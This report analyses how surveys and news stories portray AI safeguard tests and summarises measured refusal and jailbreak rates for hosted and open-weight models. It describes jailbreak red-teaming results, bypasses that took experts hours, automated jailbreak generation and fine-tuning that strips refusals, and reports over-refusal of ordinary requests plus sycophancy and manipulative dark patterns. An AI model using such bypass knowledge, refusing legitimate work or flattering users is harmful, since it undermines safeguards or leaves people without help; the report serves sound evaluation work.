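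The same survey tested what people knew about current AI. Just under half correctly judged AI's ability to deceive humans. People with high scores overall were more worried about advanced AI, but frequent users and self-described experts tended to have views closer to those of low scorers. Together with Mishra's finding about regular users, this suggests that frequent chatbot use doesn't teach people much about how chatbots work or what could go wrong.

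### Awareness of models that anyone can download

There is even less evidence about what the public believes about open-weight models. In September 2023 the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,118 American voters for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that favours stronger regulation. According to AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models and 23% supported it.

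Voters may not have understood what they were opposing. In a note on the wording, AIPI explained that the poll's designers had simplified the question because they thought most respondents probably wouldn't know what a model's weights were. The result shows unease about powerful AI spreading freely, but it can't show whether voters knew that people were already downloading models or that fine-tuning can remove refusals.

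The poll is now mainly of historical interest, since it came well before gpt-oss and GLM-5.3. Newer figures on how many people know that open-weight models exist are hard to find. Unclear terminology makes them harder to collect. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that open-source AI has no agreed definition and that people often equate it with open weights. Respondents who say they have heard of "open-source AI" might mean published weights, free software in general, or a chatbot that costs nothing.

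Testing whether people recognise a technical term can also make them look more ignorant than they are. In the Searchlight survey, only 51% knew what "hallucination" means when applied to AI. Mishra takes this as evidence that half the public doesn't know chatbots make things up, but some people may know this without knowing the word. Someone who has never heard of "weights" may also know, from a friend who does it, that an AI model can run on a gaming computer.

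A survey could avoid the terms by describing the models in plain words, but the description may give away the answer. People who have just read that anyone can download and retrain a model will probably guess that it can stop refusing. Pollsters could split the sample, asking one group how often "an AI model running on someone's own computer" refuses dangerous requests and asking the other group the same question after explaining fine-tuning. If the second group expected far fewer refusals, that would suggest that people trust those refusals because they don't know how easily someone can remove them.

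## How news stories report safeguard tests

Few people test a chatbot's safeguards themselves, so many probably learn about failed refusals from the news. A useful story names the model and version tested, and explains how the tester accessed it and how much effort the test took. If the model explained how to make a poison, the story also reports whether other models refused and whether a search engine would have found the same instructions.

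Researchers could measure how often journalists supply these facts by taking a random sample of stories and checking each one against the original test. They would also need to survey journalists, because they can't tell from a story alone whether the reporter misunderstood a distinction or cut it for space, and because editors often write the headlines. The stories discussed here are not a random sample, and most concern four tests, so they illustrate mistakes journalists make but don't show how common they are.

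### NBC News' test of OpenAI models

In *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* (October 2025), NBC News reported that it had used a single jailbreak prompt to get weapons instructions from four OpenAI models. It withheld the prompt because OpenAI appeared not to have fixed the weakness in several of them. NBC News also tried the prompt on GPT-5, then the main model in ChatGPT.

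| Model | How people could use it at the time | How often the prompt worked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | ChatGPT's main model | 0 of 20 tests |
| GPT-5-mini | ChatGPT, once a user had reached a limit on messages | 49% |
| o4-mini | ChatGPT, as an older option | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | Free download | 243 of 250 tests (97.2%) |

These figures measure how well the models' refusals hold up against this prompt. NBC News chose questions that the models would normally refuse, so o4-mini could have refused nearly every plain request for help making a weapon and still answered 93% of the time with this prompt.

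The GPT-5 result comes from only 20 tests. A prompt that worked on GPT-5 one time in ten would still fail all 20 about 12% of the time (0.9^20). NBC News could therefore rule out a success rate near GPT-5-mini's 49%, but not an occasional success.

The reporters also tried the prompt on the current major versions of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama and xAI's Grok, asking about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All four declined. That doesn't prove these models had stronger safeguards in general, since a different prompt might have worked on them and not on OpenAI's.

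NBC News asked Stef Batalis, a biotechnology research fellow at Georgetown University, to review ten answers that gpt-oss-120b had given about biological weapons. Individual steps often looked correct, but they seemed to come from different sources and probably would not have worked as a complete set of instructions.

This account is better than most. The reporters named every model, pointed out that anyone can download two of them, and explained that companies have far less control over such models. They didn't say whether they reached the hosted models through ChatGPT or the API, or where they ran the open-weight ones, so it isn't clear which filters the prompt had to get past. The headline is the weakest part because it refers to "ChatGPT safety systems", although two of the four models whose safeguards failed were not part of ChatGPT, and the safeguards on ChatGPT's main model worked.

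### How others retold the NBC story

*OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions* (Abdullahi, 2025) retold NBC's story for the technology site TechRepublic. Abdullahi kept GPT-5's refusals and explained that the open-weight models are harder to update once people have them, but left out the 93% figure for o4-mini, the refusals by the four rival models and Batalis's doubts about the instructions. The article opens by claiming that one clever prompt was enough to "turn a friendly chatbot into a weapons instructor". Abdullahi also put quotation marks around some of NBC's paraphrases, so a sentence that NBC's reporters wrote appears as a quote from Batalis.

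*Incident 1238* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, is much shorter and omits more. Its title refers to "OpenAI ChatGPT Models", although the entry lists both open-weight models among the four. It gives no rates and mentions no refusals, either by GPT-5 or by rival models. It also describes the prompt as "publicly documented", but NBC's reporters wrote that people have publicly documented thousands of jailbreaks, and they kept their own prompt secret. Anyone relying on the entry would think the bypass was easier to copy than NBC's story suggests.

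Calling all four "ChatGPT models" obscures the difference between models that a company runs and models that it has given away. A reader who sees that label next to the 97% figure might conclude that ChatGPT would refuse only about 3% of requests made with this prompt. GPT-5 refused all of them, so the reader's calibration gap would be −97 points (3 − 100). GPT-5-mini refused 51%, so the gap would be −48 points (3 − 51).

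Labeling all four models "ChatGPT" can also make readers too hopeful about a fix. According to the AI Incident Database, the findings prompted OpenAI to commit to further mitigation. NBC News had reported only that OpenAI was constantly refining its models. But OpenAI cannot update the copies of gpt-oss that people have already downloaded. A reader who thinks all four models are part of ChatGPT has no reason to expect the weakness to last longer in the two gpt-oss models.

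Some headlines generalize from one model to many. In *Frontier AI Models Giving Specific, Actionable Instructions to Perpetrate Bioterror Attack*, Wilkins retold a New York Times story for the website Futurism. The headline uses the plural "models", but in the text Wilkins reports that "at least one" gave a scientist such instructions.

Automated summaries can have the same fault. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents that includes AI-generated text. The summary in its entry *AI Chatbots Provide Detailed Instructions for Biological Weapons, Exposing Safety Failures* (2026) states that "AI chatbots, including ChatGPT" gave accurate instructions and that users can bypass the rules, but it doesn't give a model version or explain how much effort the bypass took.

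### Ten chatbots and a user planning violence

CCDH and CNN published a chatbot test in March 2026 that needed no jailbreak. Their researchers opened accounts as 13-year-old boys and ran 18 scenarios on ten chatbots in November and December 2025, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reported that the accounts were for users in the United States and Ireland and that the researchers collected more than 700 responses.

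The scenarios included school shootings, assassinations of politicians and the bombing of synagogues. The supposed teenager gave signs of violent intent, then asked about places to attack and weapons to use. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, explained that the researchers had put clues in the prompts, such as racist remarks or terms from misogynist online groups. Many of the final questions might have been unremarkable without those clues. The test therefore largely measured whether a chatbot connects a question with what the user has just revealed, whereas NBC tested a trick.

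The results by chatbot come from CCDH's key findings, as copied in the Collecting My Thoughts blog post *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*. Anthropic's Claude refused in 68% of responses and Snapchat's My AI in 54%. Perplexity assisted in 100% and Meta AI in 97%. The key findings show only that the other six (ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, DeepSeek, Character.AI and Replika) assisted in more than half. Only Character.AI explicitly encouraged violence, which it did in seven cases.

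CCDH summarized this as 8 in 10 chatbots typically assisting users who are planning violence. The eight include any chatbot that assisted in more than half of its responses, so one that helped 51% of the time would count the same as Perplexity. My AI refused in 54% of responses, which kept it out of the group by a few points.

Engadget reported that the ten chatbots, taken together, assisted in about 75% of responses. A reader who mistook "8 in 10" for the share of requests that chatbots help with would happen to be nearly right about the average but badly wrong about Claude.

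The summary line of CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, from October 2026, has a similar problem. It reported that "three in five AI models failed" a safety test by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism. That could mean three models out of five or thirty out of fifty, and how bad a failure is depends on the pass mark.

#### Not refusing, helping and enabling an attack

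Journalists used verbs with different meanings for what the chatbots did. The weakest claim was that a chatbot didn't refuse. According to Voronoi, a data graphics site, the researchers sorted responses into three groups, so a chatbot could respond without either refusing or giving usable help. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, put direct refusals at 18.9% of all responses, but this figure still needs checking against CCDH's full report. If it's right, and 75% of responses gave assistance, then about 6% did neither.

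A chatbot can discourage violence and still assist the user. Engadget reported discouragement in 12% of responses, a figure readers could easily mistake for the refusal rate. Claude refused in 68% of responses, assisted in 31% and discouraged violence in 76%. Since refusals and the remaining 1% add up to only 69%, Claude must have both discouraged and assisted the user in at least 7% of its responses, and in more if some of its refusals contained no discouragement. A reporter could accurately describe those responses either as warnings or as help with an attack.

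The answers described as having "helped" varied widely. ChatGPT gave maps of a high school campus to a user interested in school violence, and Copilot said it needed to be careful, then gave detailed advice on rifles. CCDH was testing how a chatbot responds to someone who has just hinted at a massacre, and by that standard providing the maps is a failure, even though they may well be on the school's website.

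To show that a chatbot had enabled an attack, researchers would have to establish that its answer was correct, that the attacker couldn't easily have found the information elsewhere, and that it made the attack more likely or more deadly. CCDH's test wasn't designed to do this. The users were researchers, and nobody attempted an attack.

Ars Technica reported that most of the chatbots gave "at least some help", which fits the evidence well (quoted in the gun-rights blog Bearing Arms, 2026). Engadget wrote "will help" in its headline, which turned a test from late 2025 into a prediction. eWeek's headline, *AI Chatbots Help Teens Plan Violence, Study Reveals* (2026), implies that real teenagers took part, but the article made the milder claim that the chatbots did not consistently stop such users.

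#### A result that keeps circulating

Ars Technica also reported that several of the companies said they had improved safety since the tests. Outsiders would have to repeat the test to check this general claim. CCDH's key findings name products such as ChatGPT and Gemini but not the models behind them, so a reader can't tell whether a company has since replaced the model that failed.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) kept using the figure after the news stories ran. According to Newsroom America, CCDH's Imran Ahmed testified to the New York City Council in October 2026, about ten months after the tests ended, and the group said afterwards that it had presented its evidence directly to lawmakers. In CCDH's account of the testimony, 8 in 10 chatbots "helped plan violent attacks". This version drops the word "typically" and doesn't say when the tests took place. In its petition,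 CCDH also describes the behavior as current, saying that chatbots like Meta AI or Gemini "will even assist" with planning mass violence. That may still be true, but tests from 2025 can't establish it.

### Headlines on two government reports

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, states in a section heading that safeguards "are improving, but remain vulnerable to jailbreaks". Headline writers working from the same material made very different choices.

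UKTN's headline, *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025), matched the report's findings most closely. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* mentioned only the improvement in the headline and covered the vulnerability in the text. Computer Weekly's headline, *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, also omitted the vulnerability but did attribute the claim.

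The press release may explain some of this, since reporters who work from a press release tend to keep its emphasis. The UK government put the warning in a subordinate clause ("While every system tested remains vulnerable to some form of bypass") and the "huge strides" in the main one. CIR Magazine repeated that clause word for word.

Another headline, *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* (Werner, 2025), written for the AI auditing firm BABL AI, gave the opposite impression, and someone who read only the headline wouldn't learn that safeguards had improved at all. The UK AI Security Institute found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, while its best-known safeguard result was a roughly 40-fold rise in the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak. These figures are hard to compare because scores on hacking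 tasks and hours of expert work measure different things, so neither headline follows from them. Counting doublings alone would put safeguards ahead, since 40-fold growth is a little over five doublings, which would take about three and a half years at one doubling every eight months.

Hyperight's *AI Security Institute Reveals Most Advanced AI Now Surpasses PhD Experts* left safeguards out altogether.

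None of the five headlines mentions that the safeguards improved in durability against experts. "AI safeguards improving" could just as easily mean that chatbots refuse more often or refuse more kinds of request. It also doesn't indicate that the safeguards on a downloaded model might be a separate matter.

In the most recent case, in November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, released the results of a covert test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* says investigators got plans for a mass-casualty bombing from two of the chatbots and plans for an attack on the electrical grid from the other two. Their prompts triggered safeguards in every case. The chatbots refused, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got round this with common techniques, spending less than 12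 hours on each chatbot. GAO acknowledged that the information wasn't new, but found that the chatbots could turn it into workable plans in hours instead of weeks or months.

The CBS News headline *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* continues with "when asked to". Someone who saw only the headline would conclude that asking was enough, but every chatbot's safeguards had responded and the investigators had to work around them. The headline of Gliha and Freeman's (2026) Scripps News story, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*, gives the same impression, but the summary line beneath it mentions that investigators bypassed safeguards. The summary line of Dille's (2026) *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* states that the guardrails "failed to prevent" the plans, which could also describe guardrails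 that did nothing at all.

One headline, Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026), did convey the bypass with the word "tricked". Raw Story explained that each chatbot refused at first, but also wrote that investigators had all four plans within 12 hours. GAO's 12-hour limit applies to each chatbot separately, so the total could have been close to 48 hours.

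Raw Story also reported the companies' replies. The companies conceded that people can extract dangerous information from their products, but objected that GAO had no control group to show what a search engine would have provided. They also said they had strengthened their safeguards since the test in May. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, pointed out that GAO had used a paid US account, and said it treats such accounts as lower risk and moderates them under different rules. If so, the result for Grok may not hold for someone using a free account in another country.

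Raw Story left out GAO's own statement that the information wasn't new, which would have made the objection about search engines more convincing. Without it, readers could easily dismiss the objection as corporate self-defence. Raw Story also left out GAO's answer to the objection, which is that the danger lies in how quickly someone can put a plan together.

### Which errors recur

The table compares several accounts on the facts a reader needs.

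| Account | Model and version | Way of access | Effort | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News | Yes | In part | One prompt, withheld | GPT-5, four rival models and an expert's review |
| Abdullahi on NBC's test | Yes | In part | One prompt | GPT-5 only |
| AI Incident Database on NBC's test | Yes, but all under the name ChatGPT | "Normal usage conditions" | One prompt, wrongly described as public | None |
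| CCDH's key findings, in Collecting My Thoughts | Products only | No | Questions from a user with violent plans | The ten chatbots with one another |
| Raw Story on GAO's test | Products only | Paid US account | Refusals, then a bypass | None, as the companies objected |
| Five headlines on the UK report | No | No | No | One, with AI's capabilities |

News stories about safeguard tests most often leave out the model version. A product name such as ChatGPT can refer to several models that behave very differently, as NBC's results show, and to different models from one month to the next. Without the version, an old result looks current, whether it was a failure or a success. In these cases, the omission mostly makes chatbots look worse than they may now be, because most of the results in circulation are failures.

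Leaving out the effort a bypass took pushes readers more consistently towards distrust. If a story says a model complied "when asked to" but testers had to bypass its safeguards, readers who take the phrase literally will expect the model to refuse plain requests less often than it does. Reporters can't fix this by playing down the failure, because a determined attacker will make the effort, and GAO's investigators needed only common techniques.

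Readers may also conclude that safeguards in general are worthless if a report doesn't mention that some models' safeguards held. Four rival models refused everything NBC News asked, but Abdullahi and the AI Incident Database both left this out.

The British headlines are the main exception. Saying only that safeguards are "improving" encourages too much trust, particularly among readers who don't know that the testers eventually got past every system.

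These stories probably lead people to underestimate how often the main chatbots refuse a plain request. That fits the complaint that the press is too pessimistic, but only for hosted models. The stories do much less to correct the belief that a downloaded model is as well guarded as ChatGPT. CCDH and GAO tested consumer chatbots, so reporters covering those tests had no particular reason to mention published weights. NBC's test did include open-weight models, and their safeguards failed more often than those of any other models tested. Of the accounts in the table, only NBC's and Abdullahi's explained that a company has less control over a model once people can download it.

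## What hosted models refuse when tested

The best-protected hosted models now refuse nearly every direct request for help with dangerous biology, and most attempts to trick them fail. Other hosted models refuse less often, and protection against more ordinary harms tends to be weaker.

Testers measure protection in several ways that are easy to confuse. Some count how often a model refuses plain requests, some count how often jailbreak attempts succeed, and others record how many hours or dollars an attacker needs to find a method that works reliably. A model could refuse 99% of plain requests even if an expert could jailbreak it within a working day.

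### Plain requests about dangerous biology

The clearest recent figures on plain requests come from BioTIER, a test by SecureBio, an organisation that assesses the biological risks of AI models. PhD-level specialists wrote its 542 prompts. Some concern the few topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, and others concern risky research that SecureBio thinks only verified scientists should get help with. A model should refuse both kinds if an ordinary user asks. It should answer the rest, which are harmless, though some are borderline.

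In early November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts, according to SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026). Grok 4.7 refused about 80%, down from 88.5% a month earlier. Someone who assumed that every chatbot refuses such requests at Grok's rate would underestimate Claude's rate by about 19 percentage points.

A refusal rate can change a lot without a new model. In SecureBio's test, the refusal rate for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 46% of the hazardous prompts in the first run to 74% in a later run. The model itself made all the refusals at first, but a separate filter later made nearly all of them, so Google had probably added a filter or tightened an existing one.

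Developers usually release a new model with a system card, a document that reports the results of safety tests. The card describes the safeguards as they were around the launch, so a journalist who quotes it accurately a few months later may still give readers an outdated figure.

### How long experts need to get past the safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute measures how much effort it takes to get past AI safeguards. Its staff work with leading AI companies and pose as attackers, trying to get answers that a company's rules forbid. They look for a universal jailbreak that gets answers about as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. By December 2025, they had found one for every system they had tested.

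The 40-fold improvement that the British government announced comes from comparing two systems that companies released six months apart. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the second system's safeguards took more than 7 hours, about 42 times as long, and required a new method.

The difference is real, but two systems are too few to establish a trend. The institute doesn't name them, so readers can't tell whether one company improved its safeguards or two companies had different ones. The ratio also depends on the first system having a publicly known weakness, since an expert starting from scratch might have needed much longer than 10 minutes. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas.

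However, the institute also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems. Experts often found it much easier to get help with other kinds of misuse than with biological misuse. Even within a single kind of misuse, some systems answered certain harmful requests without a jailbreak.

More capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards. The institute compared models' scores on a science test with how well they had resisted attacks in a public contest. The scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute thinks the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into it.

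In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The 7-hour figure for expert work may overstate the protection against an attacker who has such a tool, because software can do some of the searching.

### Costs and success rates in 2026

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four models under identical conditions to find how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It published the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). Getting that help cost under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the testers did not get it from Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Many people could afford $300, though they would also need to know how to use it to get past the safeguards. All four companies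 have since released newer models.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for harmful capabilities, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds against some of those newer models. The attacks include single messages and longer conversations.

| Model (November 2026) | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
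| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates are low, but repeated attempts raise the chance of success. If someone tried ten times to get help with biological weapons and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 25% against GPT-6.2 Astra and 47% against Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company that monitors accounts might close the attacker's account before the tenth attempt.

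Gray Swan also runs public contests with prize money. In its November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to the models, and 2.8% of the messages broke a safeguard. For the most resistant model, GPT-6.1 Terra, the rate was 0.3%. About three-quarters of the participants never succeeded, although the average participant sent more than 1,200 messages. Some of those who failed may have given up early, but the result still suggests that getting past current safeguards takes a skill that most people who try don't have.

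Bengio and colleagues report that skilled attackers using prompt injection succeed about half the time when they have ten tries. They based this on results that AI developers reported for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. They define prompt injection broadly, as giving a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards. Other people often use the term more narrowly, for instructions hidden in something the model reads, such as a web page.

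This figure is compatible with the UK institute's finding that some bypasses now take longer. It counts attempts, each of which might take a minute or a day to prepare. One success in ten attempts is enough, whereas the institute's experts were looking for a method that would work across many requests. They were also attacking the biological safeguards, which are usually the strongest. Both sets of results show the same trend, because the success rate developers reported was also falling.

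Saying that half of all attackers succeed also makes any one attempt sound more likely to work than it is. If the ten attempts were independent, a 50% chance of at least one success would mean a 6.7% chance each time (1 − 0.5^(1/10)), or about one in fifteen.

### Why the strongest filters cover only a few harms

Filters can account for nearly all of a model's refusals without anyone outside the company noticing. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, SecureBio tested several versions with the same underlying model but different safeguards. Some of the test requests sought help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders for dangerous sequences. Every version with the full set of safeguards refused all of these requests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). An early version without the biological filters refused only 2.1%.

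SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, and a week later OpenAI provided an updated version that refused every request even with the filters off. A customer using the finished product would have seen the same refusals with either version. The difference matters if an attacker gets past the filters, or if OpenAI turns them off for a customer it trusts.

Companies concentrate their strongest measures on a few kinds of harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) tracks dangerous capabilities in three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Fraud and self-harm are not among them. One reason for this focus is that a single successful biological attack could kill a very large number of people.

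Another reason, the UK AI Security Institute suggests, is that companies can more easily block requests with few innocent uses. Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask how to make a pathogen spread more easily, and those who do can apply for special access. But a question about which household chemicals are poisonous is far more likely to come from a worried parent than from a poisoner, so a filter strict enough to stop poisoners would also block many parents.

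Hacking is an awkward case because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Anthropic lets all users of its model Claude Opus 5 look for weaknesses in source code, the form in which programmers write a program. That helps people secure their own software. It still blocks searches for weaknesses in compiled programs, the form that computers run, because attackers use such searches more often.

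Anthropic's safeguards against hacking seem to be strong. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that breaking them was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, which does not rule out less serious ones. The company was judging its own products, but FAR.AI's test gives the claim about Fable 5 some independent support.

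### Everyday harms

Where a company has no dedicated filter, protection depends more on how it trained the model to respond, and results for everyday harms are mixed. Anthropic found that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 generally handled harmful requests about as well as its earlier models, but responded worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. They also had room to improve in some areas of child safety.

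Anthropic dealt with most of these problems by changing the system prompt of claude.ai, the standing instructions that its own app gives the model. That may not help people who use the same model through another company's app, because that company writes its own system prompt.

A safeguard should sometimes produce a careful reply instead of a refusal. When someone mentions suicide, for example, a flat refusal to talk could make things worse. Developers therefore have to test whole conversations as well as single requests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes mental health tests in which simulated users pressure the model.

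Claude Opus 5.5 refused 99% of hazardous biology requests, while most chatbots in the CCDH test usually helped users who hinted at planning violence. However, CCDH tested older models, and its test focused on how they reacted to those hints. A model that is good at recognising dangerous questions may still miss signs that a user is dangerous.

Refusals offer even less protection against milder harms such as flattery and manipulation, because the user hasn't asked for anything that a model should refuse. Gray Swan reports that Gemini 4 Hydrogen, another of Google's November models, has a rate of 17.0% for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 30.7% for dark patterns (steering users against their own interests). A chatbot that goes along with a user's conspiracy theory fails in a similar way.

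### One model with two sets of safeguards

In November 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards for biology and hacking. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions.

Anthropic has used this arrangement since the first pair. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* described Fable as a Mythos-class model "made safe for general use". *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, explains that the second pair were also the same model, with filters added to Fable. A tester could therefore correctly report that Fable refuses a question and that Mythos answers it.

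Different models can also share a set of safeguards. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that it allowed everyone to use Opus 5 to search source code for weaknesses. According to SecureBio, Anthropic later gave Opus 5.5 safeguards similar to Fable 5.1's. A refusal rate therefore applies to a product at a particular time, and knowing the underlying model isn't enough to predict it.

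A survey question about what "Claude" refuses would therefore have at least two right answers, one for the product open to everyone and one for the product for vetted organisations. A news story could also easily omit this distinction. If a journalist reported that "Anthropic's latest model" helped a security researcher attack a test network, readers might wrongly assume that the public version would do the same for them.

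### Refusing harmless requests

Safeguards can also stop people from getting help they should have. To account for this, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and leaves out bias and manipulation because the right response to those is a matter of judgement.

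This opposite error can be large. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, by the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when testers counted its refusals as wrong answers. That moved it from second place to 94th. The safeguards had apparently blocked about two in five questions on an ordinary exam.

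Safeguards sometimes send a blocked request to another model instead of refusing it, so the user gets an answer, but possibly a worse one. In another test, made up of tasks for AI agents, Fable 5's safeguards sent some of the tasks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The pass rate was 22.8% on the tasks Fable 5 handled itself, 17.6% on those sent to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall, which implies that roughly 15% of the tasks went to the older model.

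Yet Anthropic's system card for the same model reports very low refusal rates for harmless requests. These findings can both be right, because the system card covered topics such as wellbeing and bias, where the model's own training mostly determines what it refuses, while the science questions triggered the filters for specialised subjects.

In August 2026, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The earlier exam result therefore shouldn't be used to describe the current version. Anthropic said Fable 5.1's hacking filters would still block some harmless uses "out of an abundance of caution", though they made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's had at launch.

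SecureBio's figures show the same change in Claude Opus 5.5. Between 29 October and 5 November 2026, the share of harmless biology prompts it answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while its refusals of hazardous prompts barely changed. So a company can sometimes get a model to refuse fewer harmless prompts without making it answer more hazardous ones. Grok 4.7 answered between 97% and 99% of the harmless prompts but refused fewer of the hazardous ones.

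If dangerous requests are rare, most of the people stopped by even a good filter will be innocent. Suppose that 1 in 100 biology questions is hazardous and that the rest resemble SecureBio's harmless prompts. At Opus 5.5's November rates, 10,000 questions would lead to 99 correct refusals (99% of 100) and about 4,287 mistaken ones (43.3% of 9,900). Nearly 98% of refusals would be of legitimate questions. The true share should be lower, because most real questions are probably less similar to hazardous ones than SecureBio's prompts are, but mistaken refusals are why companies keep adjusting their filters.

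Mistaken refusals could also mislead people about safeguards. If a chatbot blocks a student's homework question about viruses, the student may conclude that it is strict about everything, even though it may have no such filter for scams or conversations about self-harm.

### Results by type of harm

The table covers hosted models only, and the protections in the middle column vary between companies.

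| Type of harm | Usual protection | What tests show |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Refusal training, dedicated filters, account monitoring, special access for vetted researchers | Claude Opus 5.5 refuses about 99% of hazardous biology prompts and Grok 4.7 about 80% (SecureBio). A single jailbreak attempt succeeds 1.4% to 6.2% of the time against three recent GPT and Gemini models (Gray Swan). |
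| Cyberattacks | Refusal training and dedicated filters, with wider access for some security work | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in a test that also covered chemical and biological attacks, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*). |
| Planning violence | Mainly refusal training, with human review of some conversations | Ten chatbots together assisted in about 75% of responses in late 2025, with large differences between them (CCDH). |
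| Suicide and self-harm | Training, system prompts, and in some apps a switch to a more suitable model | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 did worse than earlier models in some conversations, which Anthropic largely fixed in its own app (Anthropic). |
| Flattery and manipulation | Training, since there is often no harmful request to refuse | Gemini 4 Hydrogen had rates of 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns (Gray Swan). |
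| None (harmless biology questions) | Adjustments to filters to reduce mistaken blocks | Claude Opus 5.5 answered 56.7% in November 2026, up from 37.3% a week earlier (SecureBio). |

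## What open-weight models and uncensored forks refuse

An open-weight model often refuses plainly malicious requests in the form its developer released. Those refusals are usually easier to bypass than the ones on the best-protected hosted models, and uncensored forks refuse very little.

### Models as their developers released them

In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

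The four American models in the test included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, so the test doesn't compare open models with closed ones. The 8% figure also depends on which jailbreak the testers chose. NBC News used a different one and got past gpt-oss in 97% of its tests.

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results of this evaluation as evidence that "American AI dominates". Because the evaluation had a political side, a similar finding from outside government is useful.

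*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model refused every direct request for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When the testers attacked its safeguards with methods they thought needed little skill, they succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every category. They used DeepSeek's own API, so the attacks also got past any filters the company was running there.

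DeepSeek V4 Pro refuses 100% of harmful requests when they are asked plainly but answers nearly all of them when they use one of these attacks, so a journalist could truthfully report either result. Someone who expected it to refuse 80% would have a calibration gap (expected minus actual refusal rate) of −20 points for plain requests and at least +78 points for requests that use an attack.

The wording of a request can affect whether a model refuses it, even without a jailbreak. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers wrote 30 hacking requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on a known flaw in browser software, which the testers presented without any malicious framing.

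Real attackers have no reason to announce a bad purpose, so the ten tasks are probably closer to how they would use the model. But security researchers do the same work for good reasons, and a model that refused these tasks would be less useful to them.

Refusals also did little to hinder Britain's AISI when it measured open models' hacking skills in July 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering (taking software apart to see how it works), but the testers got past these refusals by retrying a few times.

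GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but more often and in more detail than the American ones. CAISI measured how fully the models answered and didn't check whether the answers were correct.

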